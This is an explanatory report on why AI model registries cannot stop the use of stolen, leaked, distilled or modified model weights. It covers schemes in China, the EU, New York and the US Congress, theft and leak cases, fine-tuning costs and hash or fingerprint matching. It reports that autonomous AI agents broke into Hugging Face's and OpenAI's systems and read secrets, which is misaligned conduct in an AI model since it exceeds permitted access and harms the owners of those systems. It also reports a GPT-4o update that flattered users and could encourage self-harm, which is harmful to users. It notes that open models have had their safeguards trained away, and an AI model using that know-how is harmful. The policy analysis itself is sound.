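# Why AI model registries cannot prevent the use of stolen or modified models

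## What is an AI model registry, and which ones exist?

An AI model registry is an official list of powerful AI models, or of the services built on them or the companies that make them, with some required information about each. Governments keep similar lists of companies, medicines, industrial chemicals and civilian nuclear material. China announced its first AI registry in 2021. The European Union's AI Act provides for two, one for the largest models and one for AI products in sensitive fields such as policing and education. New York State has passed a law requiring large AI developers to register from January 2027, and a bill before the US Congress would do something similar nationwide. Registries mainly give officials information. Before officials can question a developer about a model, or punish someone over it, they need to know that the model exists and who is responsible for it.

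The model itself is a set of files containing nearly all numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. To run the trained model, a computer combines the weights with a user's input to compute an answer. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

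Most people who use AI never handle the file that contains a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a company that keeps the weights on servers it controls, and the company can log a request, refuse it or close the account. It can't do this when somebody else has the file and runs the model on private hardware. Some developers publish their weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 3, and these models are called open-weight. Thieves can also take weights that a company meant to keep. Whoever has the file can alter the model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. For example, it turned a GPT-3 model that only continued text into the conversational ChatGPT.

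### How a registry differs from a licence

A developer who registers a model can go ahead after handing over information, but one who needs a licence must first get approval from an official, who can refuse. The United States moved some way toward licensing in 2026. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that the administration had not published the framework behind its system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put licensing into law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, developers could not release any advanced model without approval under the bill.

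Safety standards govern a developer's conduct or its product, for example how well it must protect its servers or which tests a model must pass, and a regulator may enforce them long after the product has gone on sale. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed design for a national registry, recommends against attaching licences or mandatory standards to the registry. It argues that nobody yet knew how to test a model for safety with much confidence, so binding rules would lock in immature methods and slow releases. It proposes starting with a light tracker that governments could build on later. Legislators have since grown more ambitious. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the current American proposals, would require models to meet government-set standards and would place government evaluators inside the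 companies.

An incident report is filed in response to a specific event. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe that one had happened. The definition includes theft of a model's weights and unauthorised access to them. The bill also creates a register, but officials would learn that a model had been stolen from the incident report, not the register, and only if the developer had noticed.

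### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The best-known American proposal is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published in July, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It argued that only the companies building the largest models knew what they were building and how they were testing it, and that even these companies could only guess about one another. It called for governments to know at least who was training such models and whether anyone's use of them might break existing law, such as export controls or the rules against biological weapons.

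Under the proposal, developers of generative models near or slightly above GPT-4's level would have to give a secure government office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be banned. Developers would keep the models and the training data themselves. This has a security advantage that the proposal does not spell out, since an office that held the weights of every leading model would be one of the industry's most attractive targets for theft. But it also means that the office would have no copy of a model to compare with a suspicious file.

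Hadfield and colleagues expect most or all compliance to come from people who "mean no harm to society". They see the registry as valuable partly because it separates these people from the rest, since a developer who avoids such a mild requirement invites closer scrutiny. This is plausible for a company training a model of GPT-4's size, because the project takes many chips and people, and somebody will probably reveal it. It is much less plausible for a person who has merely obtained a copy, because officials must know that an unregistered model exists before they can investigate it.

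The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues fills in the detail. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. It gives the registry four purposes:

- letting governments monitor what leading models can do;
- helping regulators find the models to which a rule applies;
- giving legislators a basis for new rules;
- building technical expertise in the public sector.

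Stopping people from running a copy of a model is not one of the registry's purposes. The paper concedes that open models "cannot be controlled after they're deployed", because there is no single point at which anyone could deny access and other people may already have reproduced the model. It concludes that regulators may need to hold open models to higher standards before release, and so should know which models are open. The registry would record whether users can access the weights, training data and source code.

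Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether over the internet or as a download, and then confirm or update the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration during development, since a model can do harm before its release, for instance if its weights leak during testing. But they argue that this would require a much larger government operation and would cover many experiments that never reach the public. Their choice is reasonable if the main worry is the effect of launched products, but a model stolen from a laboratory before launch may never have had an entry.

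### Which models count, and when a new version needs a new entry

A registry of every AI model would be useless, so each scheme needs a threshold for registration. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to base it on what a model can do, but tests of dangerous ability were not reliable enough, so they used the model's size and how much went into training it. Their example values appear below, next to the largest models they knew of. A model that exceeded any one of these values would have to be registered.

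| Measure | Threshold | Largest known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 10²⁶ operations | about 10²⁵ (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Training data | 10¹⁴ tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) |
| Active parameters | 10¹² | probably none above 10¹² |
| Computation used in training, high-risk fields only | 10²³ operations | no figure given |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Tokens are the words or parts of words into which a developer splits training text. Parameters are the same thing as weights, and the design counts the active ones because some models use only a small share of their weights for any given input. The lower figure of 10²³ applies to models that are trained mainly on data from a dangerous field or have been shown to make it easier for newcomers to do harm in that field. These fields are nuclear and radiological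 technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI systems' ability to copy and improve themselves.

These values are meant to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. Two of them came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both use the 10²⁶ figure.

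A registration threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. Over two years, it would fall by a factor of six to eight, so a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with fewer than 2 × 10²⁵, and would not have to register the result. They therefore want regulators to keep adjusting the criteria. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the official in charge raise the thresholds by regulation, after a review at least every two years, but not lower them. Raising them could reduce the burden on smaller firms, but it could also leave dangerous models unregistered.

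A registry also has to define what counts as a new model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 the family had grown to at least fifty. To avoid requiring a full entry for every version, the 2024 design lets a developer group related versions into a family and describe only the strongest. A new version needs a full entry if it exceeds the strongest registered one by some margin, a suggested 20%, in size, total training computation or amount of data. A similar jump on a test of some dangerous capability would also require one. For smaller changes, the developer reports only the new version's name.

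If the strongest version in a family took 10²⁶ operations to train, the next full entry is required at 1.2 × 10²⁶. A round of fine-tuning that adds 10²³ operations raises the total by only a tenth of one percent, so the registry would gain only a name, however differently the new version behaved. The capability trigger is meant for this case, but it depends on tests that, as the paper acknowledges, did not yet exist in reliable form. The paper also proposes that a version released long enough after the first registration, three years in its example, would need a complete entry regardless of size. Elsewhere it proposes that any model deployed more than two years after that date must start a new family. These limits fit together poorly, because the two-year limit would nearly always apply first.

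All this concerns a developer's own versions. The 20% rule has little effect when someone else downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, because that person has no model family on the list and may never offer the result to the public.

### Could an entry identify a copy?

To recognise a copy, an investigator needs something to match it against. The simplest candidate is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files give identical hashes, and changing even one number in the file changes the hash. A fingerprint is looser: some measurable trait of a model's weights or answers that can survive a degree of alteration. Hadfield and colleagues ask for neither, only for the four descriptions mentioned above. The list in McKernon and colleagues' summary runs to eleven kinds of information:

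- the developer's identity and contact details;
- openness;
- size;
- training computation;
- training data;
- architecture, meaning the model's internal layout;
- hardware;
- security measures;
- test results;
- functions;
- monitoring after release.

No hash or fingerprint appears there either.

Some of these items could still help a little. Developers would report the total number of parameters to within 10%, and also the number and types of layers, the successive stages through which a model processes its input. An investigator who had seized a model file could count both and rule out most of the registry. But fine-tuning normally changes neither, so the entry cannot distinguish an illicit copy from lawful models fine-tuned from the same open-weight model. An investigator who can only exchange messages with a suspicious service cannot count layers at all. McKernon and colleagues also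 want the architecture description kept vague, with enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones that perform differently, but not enough for a reader to rebuild it.

The most promising item for identifying a model is its scores on individual test questions, which a registry might request where the developer has them. A pattern of right and wrong answers over thousands of questions is a crude fingerprint, and an official could put the same questions to a suspect model. But the paper gives these scores as an example of what a registry could request to allow closer analysis of a model's abilities, not as a means of identification.

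The hash is probably missing because the designers were thinking about companies that launch products, which can be identified well enough by a model name and a telephone number. Secrecy does not explain the omission. McKernon and colleagues worry about what a registry might leak, and cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records. Leaking the weights that way would be terrible, but a registry could store a hash of them without that risk, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

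### The schemes in force and under debate

The next table sets the two proposals beside the actual schemes.

| Scheme | Who registers | What they register | When | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 proposal | Developers of models near or above GPT-4's level | Each model, in four descriptions | Before anyone deploys or uses it | A secure national office |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 design | Developers of models above any one threshold | Each model or family, in eleven kinds of information | Before public release, with updates twice a year | The national government |
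| China, generative AI filing (in force) | Providers of services to the public that could sway opinion | Each service, with a safety assessment | Before launch | The Cyberspace Administration, through its provincial offices |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Each model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or foreseeing it | The European Commission |
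| EU AI Act, high-risk database | Providers of AI products in listed fields | Each product, with its provider and purpose | Before it goes on the market | An EU database |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The company | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
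| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) | Frontier developers above a revenue and a spending test | The company | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying | The Commerce Department |

China's registries list services. The 2021 scheme covers algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and McKernon and colleagues report that providers must file their name, field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. Rules issued in 2023 added a separate filing, with a safety assessment, for generative AI services offered to the public. A company that builds an application on another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration with the local office. By 30 June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 988 filed services and 598 registered applications. These numbers are large compared with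 those in the West, but they do not show how many models are in use. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a firm that runs a downloaded model for its own staff does not have to file it. This exemption fits the system's purpose, which McKernon and colleagues describe as primarily to manage AI's effect on public opinion, because a model used only within a firm has little such effect.

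The European Union comes closest to a true list of models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, which can also designate smaller models and must publish a list of all models in this category. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the architecture and the number of parameters, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties began in August 2025. Commission guidelines from July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

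The EU's high-risk database, by contrast, covers finished products according to their use, including AI for critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. McKernon and colleagues call it mainly a contact directory, which seems fair. The same model might underlie dozens of entries or none. The AI Act originally set the registration duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

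In New York the entry is a company. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it early the next year. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must file a statement that names the company, its owners and its contacts. (New York City has had a list of its own since 2019, but that one covers the algorithmic tools of city agencies.)

The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern at the federal level. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft's frontier provisions with state laws. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed on July 23, 2026, with three sponsors from each party, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. The July version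 would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists New York's law among the targets. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4, 2026 that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model.

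A register of developers can contain very little, as the July text shows. A company would state its business names, addresses, main owners and three points of contact, and the Commerce Department would publish the list without the contact details. The company would renew the statement every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed owners. The developer would publish information about each model on its own website, in a report posted before or at release that covers the model's intended use, restrictions and risk assessments. It would have to post a report again if it later published the weights.

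The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require registration only from developers that have trained a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A group that spent $1 million on rented chips to fine-tune a stolen frontier model would fall far below the spending threshold, so it would not have to register.

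## How does a copy of a model come to run outside its developer's control?

Someone who wants to run a model outside its developer's control needs the weights and hardware with enough memory to hold them. Many people also modify the model to compress it, add knowledge or skills, or stop it from refusing requests. Closely guarded weights are hard to obtain, but the later steps cost little and use far too little computation to reach a registration threshold.

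### Theft by outsiders

A company that serves a model to millions of people has to load the weights onto many servers, often in several data centres and sometimes in another company's buildings. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of safeguards from an American research institute, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them off local devices and limiting access to staff who need it for their role. These measures reduce the number of places where a thief could find a usable file, but they can't eliminate them all, because chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights to compute an answer.

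How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each corresponding to a kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A lone professional looking for an easy target | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
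| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | The routine operations of leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, since an outsider can't inspect most of what separates one level from the next.

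It matters less for the main conclusion, which Anthropic largely shares. In an August 2026 risk report, the company described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together software flaws nobody else knows about. It added that no frontier developer could stop them. RAND expects a company at level 3 to cope with insiders, so Anthropic's description is at least compatible with a rating slightly below level 3.

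The companies are trying to improve their security. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. But levels 4 and 5 require a developer to withstand a government willing to spend years on an attack, and new staff won't make that possible quickly.

Several break-ins in 2026 suggest that less capable attackers can also get surprisingly far. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In July, Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, detected an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which gained access to some internal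 datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's own. They had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. None of this amounts to the theft of a leading model, and copying hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed is harder than reading a password, but an intruder with working credentials is much closer to doing it.

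McKernon and colleagues' registry design asks developers to describe their security measures, so officials might know in advance that a company was poorly protected, but they would have to rely on the company to tell them about an actual theft. Developers have not always disclosed breaches publicly. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public found out only in July 2024, from The New York Times. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would improve on this, but only where the developer had noticed that someone reached the weights.

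### Insiders, and companies that hold other people's models

An employee with access can copy a developer's files without breaking in. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights. He began copying them in May 2022, and Google did not discover it until more than a year later, even though it had good reason to watch for theft and could see its own network. A registry office would have been less able to detect the copying, because it would have had only an entry with a contact's telephone number.

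Developers also hand weights to other companies. A business that has fine-tuned a model often rents servers from a specialist to run it, which gives the specialist a copy of the weights. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On October 6 it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. On October 24 intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money.

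Fireworks initially found no sign that anyone had reached its customers' models. A month later it concluded that intruders had accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's bulletin, says the incomplete models were unfinished weights belonging to a few customers, and that Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked.

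Unfinished weights may be almost worthless or almost as good as the final version, depending on how far training had progressed. Either way, the case fits badly with a list of frontier developers, because Fireworks mainly holds and runs models for others, and a customer's lightly fine-tuned model would rarely need its own entry. Customers learned of the breaches slowly. Fireworks first contacted Notion, which makes workplace software, on November 2, but did not warn it until November 6 that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

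The criminals may have wanted access to accounts rather than model weights. Fireworks connected the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which thieves steal a company's login to an AI service and resell the access. Greig cites Google researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations. No copy of the model leaves the provider's servers in these cases, so the provider can end the misuse within minutes by cancelling the stolen login, which it cannot do once someone has stolen the weights.

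### Leaks by people who had permission

The two best-known leaks of weights involved no hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Each person who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Meta sent removal requests to websites that hosted or linked to the weights, which made the files slightly harder to find, but people went on using them.

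A model leaked from the French developer Mistral in a similar way the following January. An anonymous user uploaded a compressed model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's paid service. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral didn't insist on the files' removal. By then other users were decompressing the model, fine-tuning it and combining it with other models.

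Officials would have learned about both leaks from the internet, like everyone else. Neither model would probably have been registered. LLaMA's largest version took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold, and Miqu was an older prototype that Mistral had shared with selected customers. Under a rule that requires registration only before public release, a company could lawfully give such a prototype to dozens of partners without registering it.

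These leaks were also easy to notice because the leakers wanted an audience. If someone receives weights under contract and quietly keeps a second copy, the public sees no sign of it.

### Published weights

Most copies that run outside a developer's control got there with the developer's permission. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion weights, in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. The number of new users each month could be higher or lower, because one company's servers may download the same file many times and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of people. With so many downloads, nobody could list everyone who holds a copy.

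Casper and colleagues contrast this release with an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. When outsiders found in April 2025 that the updated model flattered users excessively and could encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for all users. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b. Withdrawing the download would make the model harder to get, but every existing copy would still work, and anyone who had one could pass it on.

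Khawam (2026) takes a similar view of export law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so any legal control has to apply at some other stage. For a registry, that stage is before release, when an official can still ask questions and the developer can still decide not to publish.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Someone who steals a closed model therefore gains a lead of perhaps a year over what anyone may lawfully download. That lead gives a state or a rival company a strong reason to attempt the theft, but an ordinary criminal has less reason to, since a model only slightly behind is available without any risk.

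### Distillation, or a rival without a copied file

A developer can also reproduce much of what a model can do without using its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model, called the teacher, many questions and trains another model, called the student, on the answers.

In the version of the method that became well known in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. Someone who can only buy answers from a company usually gets just the text, but that is enough to train on. The text consists of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

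−Σ log p(tᵢ | the question and all tokens before tᵢ),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token that the teacher actually wrote. As this sum falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would. The calculation is the same one that developers use for ordinary fine-tuning, with another model's answers as the examples.

Two weeks after LLaMA's release, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers collected from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They needed a copy of LLaMA's weights to do this, but not OpenAI's. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original, and the project cost less than $600.

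In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation…* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies are distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, is said to have trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

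The American companies restrict access from China and forbid this use in their terms. The advisory describes several ways around the restrictions, including a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide who the real user is. The Chinese companies also spread their requests over many accounts and cloud providers so that the pattern isn't visible in any single one.

Parts of the advisory look careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. The claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development also needs some qualification. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even 10 billion tokens of output from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. A small amount of excellent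 material late in training can improve a model disproportionately, so the agencies may still be right about where some of the abilities came from. But the companies also had to do a great deal of expensive training themselves.

Distillation poses a different problem for a registry than theft does, because the student has its own weights and may have a different number of layers, so there is no file that officials could describe as a copy. If the student is large enough, its developer might even correctly register it as a new model. Only an honest answer about training data would connect the two entries. The teacher's developers are best placed to notice distillation because they can see the requests as they arrive. The agencies therefore direct all three of their main recommendations to these developers, advising them to look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers that suspected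 distillers receive, and share information with other companies.

Several of the six companies publish their models' weights. As a result, weaker versions of abilities that began in a closed American model can end up in a file that anyone may legally download.

### Changing the copy

Someone who holds the weights can change them in many ways. Compression is probably the most common. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a user can round it to a value that needs only 4. A model with a trillion weights then shrinks from 2,000 gigabytes to 500. Rounding usually makes the model a little less accurate, though some developers train their models to tolerate it.

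Merging combines two models that descend from the same original, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. For a trillion weights this takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, one addition and one division for each pair. A large model performs about as many operations when it writes thirty tokens, or one fairly long sentence. Merging changes nearly every number in the file without any training, and the new model can combine skills from both models.

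Fine-tuning takes more work. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. Two of them compute the model's prediction, and the other four work out how each weight should change. Only active weights count. For a model with 32 billion active weights and 100 million tokens of new examples, which is roughly a thousand novels, the total is

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

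This is about one five-millionth of 10²⁶. An H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would need about 53 hours for the arithmetic at a tenth of its top speed. Renting one cost about $2.50 an hour in 2025, so the total would be roughly $130, plus the cost of preparing the examples and of any failed attempts.

Memory is a more serious obstacle. Standard training keeps several extra numbers for each weight, which takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes for a trillion weights, enough to fill 200 of those chips. Most people avoid the problem by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. These form a separate file, often less than a hundredth the size of the model, which the user can share without the model itself.

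People mostly use these tools to adapt models to a language, a company's documents or a particular task. But Casper and colleagues also report that thousands of open-weight language models have had their safeguards deliberately trained away. They expect that enough fine-tuning could undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the job laborious. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are weaker still in this setting, because they are separate programs that a user who controls the computer can choose not to run.

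A registry receives no signal from any of this work. It happens on a private or rented machine and uses too little computation to require reporting. The person doing it may live in another country or may never have heard of the registry.

### Moving and running it

A private user can copy a model with a trillion weights over an ordinary internet connection in about 11 hours. At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, or 4 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second moves 10⁸ bits a second, so the transfer takes 40,000 seconds. On a 10-gigabit line of the kind that links data centres, it takes less than seven minutes.

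Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 640 gigabytes in total. The weights fit, leaving 140 gigabytes for the model's record of the conversations it is processing.

Kimi K2 has these proportions. Moonshot published its weights in July 2025 and released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version designed for 4-bit storage, in November. The files for that version total about 594 gigabytes, more than the simple estimate, because Moonshot kept some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. The transfer would therefore take about 13 hours, and eight 80-gigabyte chips would have only 46 gigabytes to spare, which is rather tight for long documents or many simultaneous users. The estimate was slightly optimistic, but the conclusion still holds. A model with twice as many weights would need about twice the storage, transfer time and chip memory.

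A server with eight H100s sold for around $300,000 in 2025, and renting one cost about $20 an hour. A patient user could spend much less. In March 2025, Apple sold a Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500. Two of these, linked together, ran Kimi K2 Thinking at about 15 tokens a second. That is slow for a business with many customers but usable for one person, who could generate a million tokens in about 18 hours. A single 80-gigabyte chip is enough to run gpt-oss-120b.

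The computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each active weight to produce a token. A million tokens therefore take 2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. The next table compares this with the other jobs, all for a model of Kimi K2's size. The figures leave out some work that grows with the length of the text.

| Job | Operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
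| Average the weights of two models | 2 × 10¹² | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Generate a million tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 5 million |
| Fine-tune on 5 billion tokens of another model's answers | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Train Kimi K2 from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 34 |

By the estimate in the last row, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 took only about 3% of the computation that would count as frontier training under New York's law or the FRONTIER Act. It was also below the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵. A registry that relied on training computation alone could therefore miss the original model as well as its copies.

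Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the copies would be impractical. To include a typical round of fine-tuning, legislators would have to set it at around 10¹⁹ operations, which would require students and small businesses to register their experiments. A lower threshold would still not cover someone who runs a copy without changing it, because the thresholds apply only to computation used in training. Even if use also counted, a server writing 10,000 tokens a second would need about 5,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

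Stolen models could be harder to run than published ones. The leading closed developers don't disclose the size of their models, which may be much larger than Kimi K2. A model with ten trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would fill 5,000 gigabytes and need at least 63 chips, or eight of the servers described above, which would cost about $2.4 million in total. The thief would also need software that could run the model, because closed models lack the public code and instructions that accompany an open release. A government or a well-funded criminal group could overcome both problems, but most individuals could not, at least until somebody else had compressed the model and written the software.

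The large size of model weights also helps developers protect them. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it announced that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If an intruder could send out only one megabit a second, 500 gigabytes would take 46 days, giving the company more time to notice. The limit protects a model only while it remains on the developer's servers, so it does not stop a customer or contractor who already has the file.

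After the transfer, the model can run without connecting to its developer or anyone else, and it keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws it. Someone who rents the chips still has an account with a cloud company, which knows who is paying even if it can't see what is running, but someone who owns the chips needs no such account. Many lawful users choose offline deployment because it requires no outside connection. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used an open-weight model on its own machines so that no data about the attack had to leave the company.

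## Can a copied or modified model be matched to its registered original?

An investigator who suspects that a model is an unregistered copy may have its files, or may only be able to send it questions over the internet. Having the files allows much stronger tests. Either way, the investigator needs something from the original to compare it with, and the registries proposed in 2023 and 2024 would not have collected that.

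### Exact copies

The simplest test compares the hashes of two files. SHA-256, the usual method for large files, gives a string of 256 bits. If H stands for this calculation, the test is whether

H(suspect file) = H(registered file).

Two different files would share a hash by accident about once in 10⁷⁷ comparisons, so a match practically proves that the files are identical. Comparing hashes also takes very little computation. Hugging Face already displays a SHA-256 hash for every large file, and could compare each upload with a list from a registry. This would have identified unaltered copies of LLaMA in 2023, because people who download a torrent all receive the same files. It would also identify models fine-tuned by adding a separate file of extra weights, because the original file still matches.

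Comparing file hashes fails as soon as one weight changes, and the new hash doesn't show how small the change was. Even saving the same weights in another format, or splitting them among more files, produces new hashes. A registry could solve the format problem by hashing each layer's numbers in a standard order, but a fine-tuned or compressed copy would still look unrelated to the original.

Fingerprints are meant to identify these altered copies. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists effectiveness, harmlessness, robustness, stealthiness and reliability as the qualities to measure. For a registry, the most important measures would be robustness, meaning that the fingerprint survives changes to the model, and how often an unrelated model appears to match. A determined adversary can weaken some fingerprints, and most published detection rates come from models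 whose makers were not trying to hide anything.

### Comparing weights

Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers. Training changes them, but traces of the starting pattern survive, and fine-tuning normally moves the weights much less than the original training did. The basic measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. If a₁, a₂ and so on are weights from the original, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the weights in the same positions in the suspect, then

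similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Identical models score 1, and a lightly fine-tuned copy scores almost 1 against its original. If two unrelated models each have a billion weights centred on zero, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. The formula works equally well on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text.

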